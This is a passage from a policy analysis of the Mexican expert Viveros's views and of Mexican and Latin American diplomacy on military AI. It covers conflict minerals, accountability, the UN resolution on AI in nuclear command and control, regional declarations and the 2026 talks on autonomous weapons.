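The first condition is plausible. *Corporate Accountability and Supply Chains of Minerals*, by the Jesuits' social justice secretariat (SJES), says the UN began calling tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold "conflict minerals" in the early 2000s because of their links to organised crime and human rights violations in conflict zones. Phones, laptops, tablets and the servers that run AI all need these metals. But the label is about two decades older than the AI boom, so AI cannot have started the problem.

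It is hard to tell how much AI has worsened conflicts over critical minerals. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* describes AI as a key driver of "digital extractivism", since data centres depend on these minerals. GC REAIM more cautiously linked demand for rare earths to deforestation, water pollution and displacement in poorly regulated regions, and to worse local conflicts only "in some cases". Nunbogu and Madani (2026) point out that wind turbines, electric vehicles, phones and defence systems also need critical minerals. Lithium, for instance, is used in batteries, so a conflict over a lithium mine would have more to do with demand for electric cars than for chips.

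Viveros would need an estimate of AI's share of mineral demand to show that AI is a major cause of these wars. Nunbogu and Madani describe polluted water and poorer health in mining communities, harms that are less dramatic than war but easier to connect to the mines. These harms also fall on people who see few of AI's benefits, so Viveros's complaint about unfairness holds even if the phrase is an overstatement.

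### Victims without a remedy

Viveros was interested in impunity before she worked on AI. She told the Carnegie Council that her first professional shock came in Palestine, where she worked with a non-governmental organisation at about 20 and found "complete impunity". In the interview with Rutkowska, she said that most human rights violations happen in the field of peace and security, with no accountability or recourse.

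AI makes it harder to hold militaries accountable, because a victim's lawyer would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw and how long the officer looked at it. Human Rights Watch argues that opaque software, military secrecy and private contractors together create an accountability gap. Rich countries have this problem too. Stronger courts at home would do little to help a family in Iran or Gaza obtain a foreign army's files.

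Weak institutions better explain the harm when a government uses military AI on its own people. GC REAIM warned that such systems can spread to policing, border control and operations against organised crime, where human rights law sets much stricter limits on killing. Several Latin American governments already send soldiers against gangs. If software marked a young man as a gang member because of his phone contacts, his safety might depend on whether a judge could make the army explain its actions. This is probably the strongest form of Viveros's argument for her own region, although it is a prediction about how governments will use the technology.

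### Precision and self-defence

GC REAIM found "little empirical evidence" that AI targeting reduces civilian harm in practice, although armies that buy these systems often say that AI makes targeting more precise. It accepted that AI might help commanders estimate civilian harm and take precautions. It also said there was empirical evidence of repeated violations, including civilians misclassified as targets. The footnotes for that claim cite a 2021 study by Viveros herself and a review of national AI policies, which is thin support for a claim about battlefield results. Secrecy makes better evidence hard to get. Viveros adds that an army's own success rate can mislead, because some systems keep changing as they take in new data.

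An accurate missile still kills the wrong person if the software selected the wrong target. And if AI lets an army find targets ten times faster, civilian deaths could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate.

The case for using AI in self-defence is stronger. Ukraine uses an AI-powered turret, Sky Sentinel, to shoot down Russian drones. Because it targets aircraft, there is much less danger of mistaking a civilian for a soldier. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that automatically destroy incoming missiles, and more than 40 states have used them. A poor country with a hostile neighbour, or with cartel drones over its police stations, has good reason to want similar defences. Viveros's reasons for keeping AI out of targeting mostly concern people, buildings and civilian vehicles, so they are weak objections to a turret that fires at drones.

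A developing country would probably import the turret, though, and even a purely defensive system may need a foreign company's updates to keep working. GC REAIM warned that unequal access to data, resources and talent could divide states into AI "haves" and "have-nots", and that weaker states could become dependent clients.

### One set of rules or two

Most AI rules exclude military use. Viveros Álvarez argues that AI is too dual-use to separate civilian from military uses, and that this exclusion makes it easier for armed groups to repurpose civilian systems. The reported use of Claude in choosing targets during the Iran campaign supports her argument, since Claude is a general-purpose model that companies use for office work.

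Viveros blames the split between civilian and military AI governance on governments' wish to keep security in national hands, but governments also have more defensible reasons for it. Soldiers may lawfully kill in war, so a safety standard for hospitals or banks would make little sense for a missile. Military systems must withstand enemies' attempts to deceive them, and GC REAIM noted that developers cannot fully publish the documentation for classified systems. Governments may agree to civilian rules more readily if those rules don't cover their weapons. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue cover only non-military AI, and including military AI would have given the United States one more reason to object to them.

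GC REAIM wanted military AI to follow civilian practice where feasible, but thought this would not be enough and supported a separate scientific panel on military AI. Viveros, by contrast, sees the division between civilian and military AI as an illusion. GC REAIM's position is more practical, because governments could agree on common rules for testing and exporting models while keeping separate rules for how soldiers may use them.

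### What the Global Commission recommended

GC REAIM met in five regions, including southern Africa, and took comments from Kenya's defence ministry. But its report has no chapter on developing countries, treats them mainly as states that lack capacity, and does not conclude that they face greater military risks overall. GC REAIM proposed a permanent dialogue on military AI and an expert network to share knowledge, testing standards and incident records. Any state could adapt its recommendations to its own starting point.

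This would help an army about to buy its first AI system, but it would do much less for civilians attacked by a foreign army with plenty of expertise. To protect those civilians, Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. GC REAIM asked for binding agreements on human control of nuclear weapons and on preventing military AI incidents, but not for such a moratorium. In the text of the 2026 summit on military AI, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments "take note" of the GC REAIM report, among other documents, a diplomatic phrase that creates no commitments.

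## Mexican and Latin American positions in multilateral AI debates

Viveros served on the Advisory Body as an individual expert and does not speak for Mexico, but her views overlap a good deal with the Mexican government's. Mexico has also taken some of the ideas they share into UN negotiations, where other governments must accept or reject them, so its record helps show how much a developing country can achieve once it has a seat in the negotiations.

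### What Mexico wants on military AI

Mexico's government set out its position on military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN, *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*. It accepts that the technology has benefits, such as faster analysis for commanders and better logistics for peacekeepers, but wants "meaningful human control" over a system from design to use. It says a legally accountable person must always decide whether to deploy, activate or cancel a weapon.

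On autonomous weapons, Mexico backed the call by Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross for negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026. It would ban weapons whose technology:

- cannot distinguish military from civilian targets
- cannot apply the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain
- has no way to cancel an attack that turns out to be wrong
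- causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury

The first and last items largely restate the law of war, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and needlessly cruel ones. Engineers could meet the third by adding an abort function. The second, proportionality, would matter most. It requires someone to weigh likely civilian deaths against the value of a particular target at a particular moment, and it is doubtful that software can do this. If it can't, Mexico's list would rule out nearly any autonomous weapon that might fire near civilians. But the ban would achieve very little if manufacturers could just assert that their products pass. Mexico asks for monitoring and accountability in the treaty but does not propose a test.

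Mexico also wants the UN to discuss autonomous weapons within the wider debate on military AI. This makes sense because a system that proposes targets to an officer today might attack them by itself after a software update. But combining the discussions could delay work on autonomous weapons, which governments have pursued for over a decade, while they have only recently begun to discuss other military uses of AI at the UN.

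In its submission, Mexico also argues that until there is clear international law, nobody should take the word "responsible" as tacit acceptance of autonomous military capabilities, and that responsibility has to mean legality and accountability. This is awkward for Viveros, whose commission, GC REAIM, has the word in its name. The commission mostly advised armed forces on how to use AI well, which assumes that they will use it. But Viveros herself objects that armies field systems that break the law, and the commission did call for some binding agreements. Mexico's warning applies more strongly to governments that sign voluntary principles on "responsible" use and then resist a treaty.

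Mexico took a harder line that October, urging governments in its *Intervención de México en el debate temático* (2025) to avoid a "narrative of benefits" about AI in war. It rejected the argument that better targeting protects civilians, saying this promotes more efficient militarisation when governments should be preventing conflicts. Viveros mainly doubts that the claimed precision is real, so good evidence of fewer civilian deaths would weaken her objection but not Mexico's. Mexico's argument is less useful once a war has started and a commander must choose between two weapons. In the same speech, the delegation encouraged funding for AI that improves compliance with the law of war, which would presumably include a tool that warned a commander about nearby civilians.

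### The resolution on AI and nuclear weapons

Mexico's clearest diplomatic success concerns nuclear weapons. In her speech as Mexico's acting representative, *Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*, Buenrostro Massieu (2025) proposed that the General Assembly's disarmament committee urgently take up the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly adopted a resolution on 1 December 2025. According to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026), Mexico led the effort, and its foreign ministry cited the danger of programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour.

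In the text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly did four things:

- It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated the weapons.
- It urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that say so, and that rule out AI systems starting a decision to use the weapons.
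- It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind anyone, even when it contains the word "demands".

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Six were among the opponents, and the other three, India, Pakistan and China, abstained, as RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, noted.

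This seems odd at first because four of them had already made similar commitments. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and the United Kingdom have a comparable policy. The Assembly mentioned both commitments in the resolution. Explaining its position on a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation said that text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same concern may have influenced the nuclear vote.

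The wording suggests a further reason. While the American and Chinese promise covers the decision to use a weapon, Mexico's text covers the entire system around that decision, which would include the software that sorts warning signals and the networks that carry orders. It also includes a request for governments to publish doctrines they may prefer to keep vague. A nuclear power could dislike both provisions even if it sincerely intends to keep a human in charge of the launch.

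Mexico has continued the campaign. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the country was promoting an initiative to keep AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). The following month, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called for human control over them because of the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend. Mexico can write a text and win a large majority for it, but so far that majority consists of countries without nuclear weapons.

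### Regional agreements

Latin America has a long history of this kind of diplomacy. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967, made the region the first populated nuclear-weapon-free zone.

In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José. In the Belén Communiqué, issued at the end, governments called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community also supported a binding instrument in its own declaration that September. Mexico joined the communiqué and endorsed the final report of a larger conference in Vienna in 2024.

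The region's ministers have dealt with civilian AI separately. Their first summit on AI ethics produced the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, which draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The Montevideo Declaration followed in 2024 and the Santo Domingo Declaration in 2026, the year of the third summit. All three are voluntary, so the region's governments have settled for weaker commitments on the systems their own ministries and police forces buy than the binding law they seek on weapons, which few of them build.

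Costa Rica has probably had the most influence on the UN's new institutions. With Spain, it led the negotiations on the August 2025 resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Viveros credited both countries during the talks, in her June 2025 interview with Carnegie Council. Costa Rica has about five million people and no large AI industry, so its role in writing the terms of two global bodies supports her view that developing countries can do more than observe. But neither body can make binding decisions, and both exclude military AI, so the powerful states gave up little by accepting them.

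### What civil society asked of the Global Dialogue

Latin American civil society organisations and academic institutions, as well as governments, addressed the July 2026 meeting in Geneva. The position paper *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), from the ethics organisation Globethics, gathers contributions from 30 civil society organisations and academic institutions, which Globethics consulted through a survey, a webinar and a meeting at the ministerial summit. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version, among them Chile's national AI centre. They can hardly speak for the whole region, but they include groups that work with indigenous communities and on women's rights, whom governments often leave out.

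Their starting point is almost the same as Viveros's: AI governance will be legitimate and effective only if it is inclusive. They note that the region receives 1.12 per cent of the world's investment in AI, while its workers label data and moderate content in often precarious conditions. The paper has ten main recommendations, several of which are quite specific:

- money for regional computing power, independent audits and training, with results that outsiders can measure
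- a fund to build language data for indigenous and creole languages, which the developers of the most advanced models would help to pay for
- a binding instrument with a monitoring body, regular reports by states and a rule against lowering existing protections
- ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is open to countries outside Europe
- a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights
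- a formal right for civil society to take part, with access to information and protection from reprisals

The signatories also want outright bans, with autonomous weapons first on their list. The list also includes mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing based on profiling, and systems that decide on credit, jobs, benefits or asylum without human oversight and a way to appeal. They would allow no exceptions for any purpose or any user, including soldiers and police.

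Many of these demands target the region's own governments. Globethics reports concern about facial recognition in Argentina, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic. A Latin American government can argue for inclusion in Geneva while monitoring its own citizens, and Viveros's call for more seats for states does not solve that problem. The civil society groups' proposal for a binding right to participate comes closer to solving it, but the same governments would have to agree to it.

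The signatories again sound like Viveros in putting present harms first, but they also want governments to prepare for risks from the most advanced models and from AI agents. Their position is more balanced than her remarks about "tomorrow world".

### Where the region divides

Argentina is the most consistent dissenter. It was the only Latin American country to vote against the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. On the same day the Assembly voted on two related texts, and the United Nations recorded these results:

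| Resolution, 1 December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | Latin American dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina against |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Argentina and Nicaragua abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Argentina and Nicaragua abstained |

The UN's summary names the nine countries that opposed the nuclear text but not the 44 that abstained, so the first row may omit some Latin American abstentions.

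Argentina and Nicaragua probably abstained for different reasons, and their other votes that day suggest that each was following its wider alliances more than any particular view of AI. Argentina joined Israel and the United States as the only opponents of a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, while Nicaragua joined China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the only opponents of a text on steps towards nuclear disarmament. Argentina's votes are also a weak guide to its domestic rules. According to Globethics, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, gave it the second-highest score of the Latin American countries listed in its index of AI and democratic values, behind Uruguay.

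Paraguay is a milder case: it voted against the membership of the Scientific Panel in February 2026, but neither opposed nor abstained on the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. Brazil and Chile did not oppose or abstain on those resolutions either. Brazil also joined Mexico and Panama in proposing treaty negotiations, while Chile's most visible contribution has been the Santiago Declaration. Most of the region thus agrees on autonomous weapons, at least enough to vote for a resolution. This agreement supports Viveros's hope of a common front better than the record of the Global South as a whole does, but it covers only one subject, on which few Latin American companies stand to lose money.

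### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 2023 the parties gave an expert group three years to draft elements of a possible instrument. By November 2025, 46 countries had said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number grew to more than 70 during the expert group's first session of 2026, when a group of African states added their support.

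In September the group adopted its final report by consensus. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress, because disagreement over definitions had long given opponents a reason to wait. The convention's review conference was to decide in November whether to open treaty negotiations.

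Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within one year. Most states at the conference wanted a mandate for a treaty, but Russia objected, and the session ended on 21 November without agreeing on a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The parties instead agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might contain no legal obligations, with a deadline of 2028.

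Mexico therefore missed its 2026 target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

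The result strengthens Viveros's case for moving the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority of states supports a resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the latest count, from autumn 2026. But voting for a resolution is easier than signing a treaty, and earlier treaties show that a majority can create a ban but can't make every state join or stay. Governments negotiated the ban on nuclear weapons through the General Assembly, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. States negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines outside the UN after the Geneva process fell short. Many countries that had owned mines joined, though several countries have recently announced plans to leave.

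An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia or the United States would not protect people from either country's army. It could still bind the countries that join, discourage companies there from making parts for banned weapons, and give Latin American governments a common rule for their own forces. Supporters of consensus can argue that weaker rules would affect more weapons if the main producers accepted them. After the November conference, however, it is uncertain whether the Geneva process will produce any rules.

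### Viveros and Mexico compared

Viveros and Mexico agree most closely on the need for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. However, Mexico wants monitoring and accountability within a weapons treaty, while Viveros wants a central agency to enforce rules on both civilian and military AI. Seven governments with wide support could not open negotiations on one class of weapon, so her agency is a much more distant prospect.

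Viveros worries more about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. Mexico wants human control over both, but its four bans apply only to autonomous weapons, so an army could keep using a system like Lavender as long as an officer approved each name.

| Issue | Viveros | Mexico | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Binding treaty, through the General Assembly if necessary | Binding treaty, with work in both Geneva and the General Assembly | Match |
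| AI and nuclear weapons | Her commission sought a binding agreement on human control | Led a non-binding resolution on human control | Her commission goes further |
| Scope of the rules | Civilian and military AI together | All military AI in one discussion | She goes further |
| Enforcement | Central agency with powers to verify and enforce | Monitoring and accountability in a weapons treaty | She goes further |
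| Decision-support systems | A greater danger than autonomous weapons | Human control, but no specific ban | Different emphasis |
| "Responsible" military AI | Served on a commission with that name | The word must not imply acceptance | Differ |
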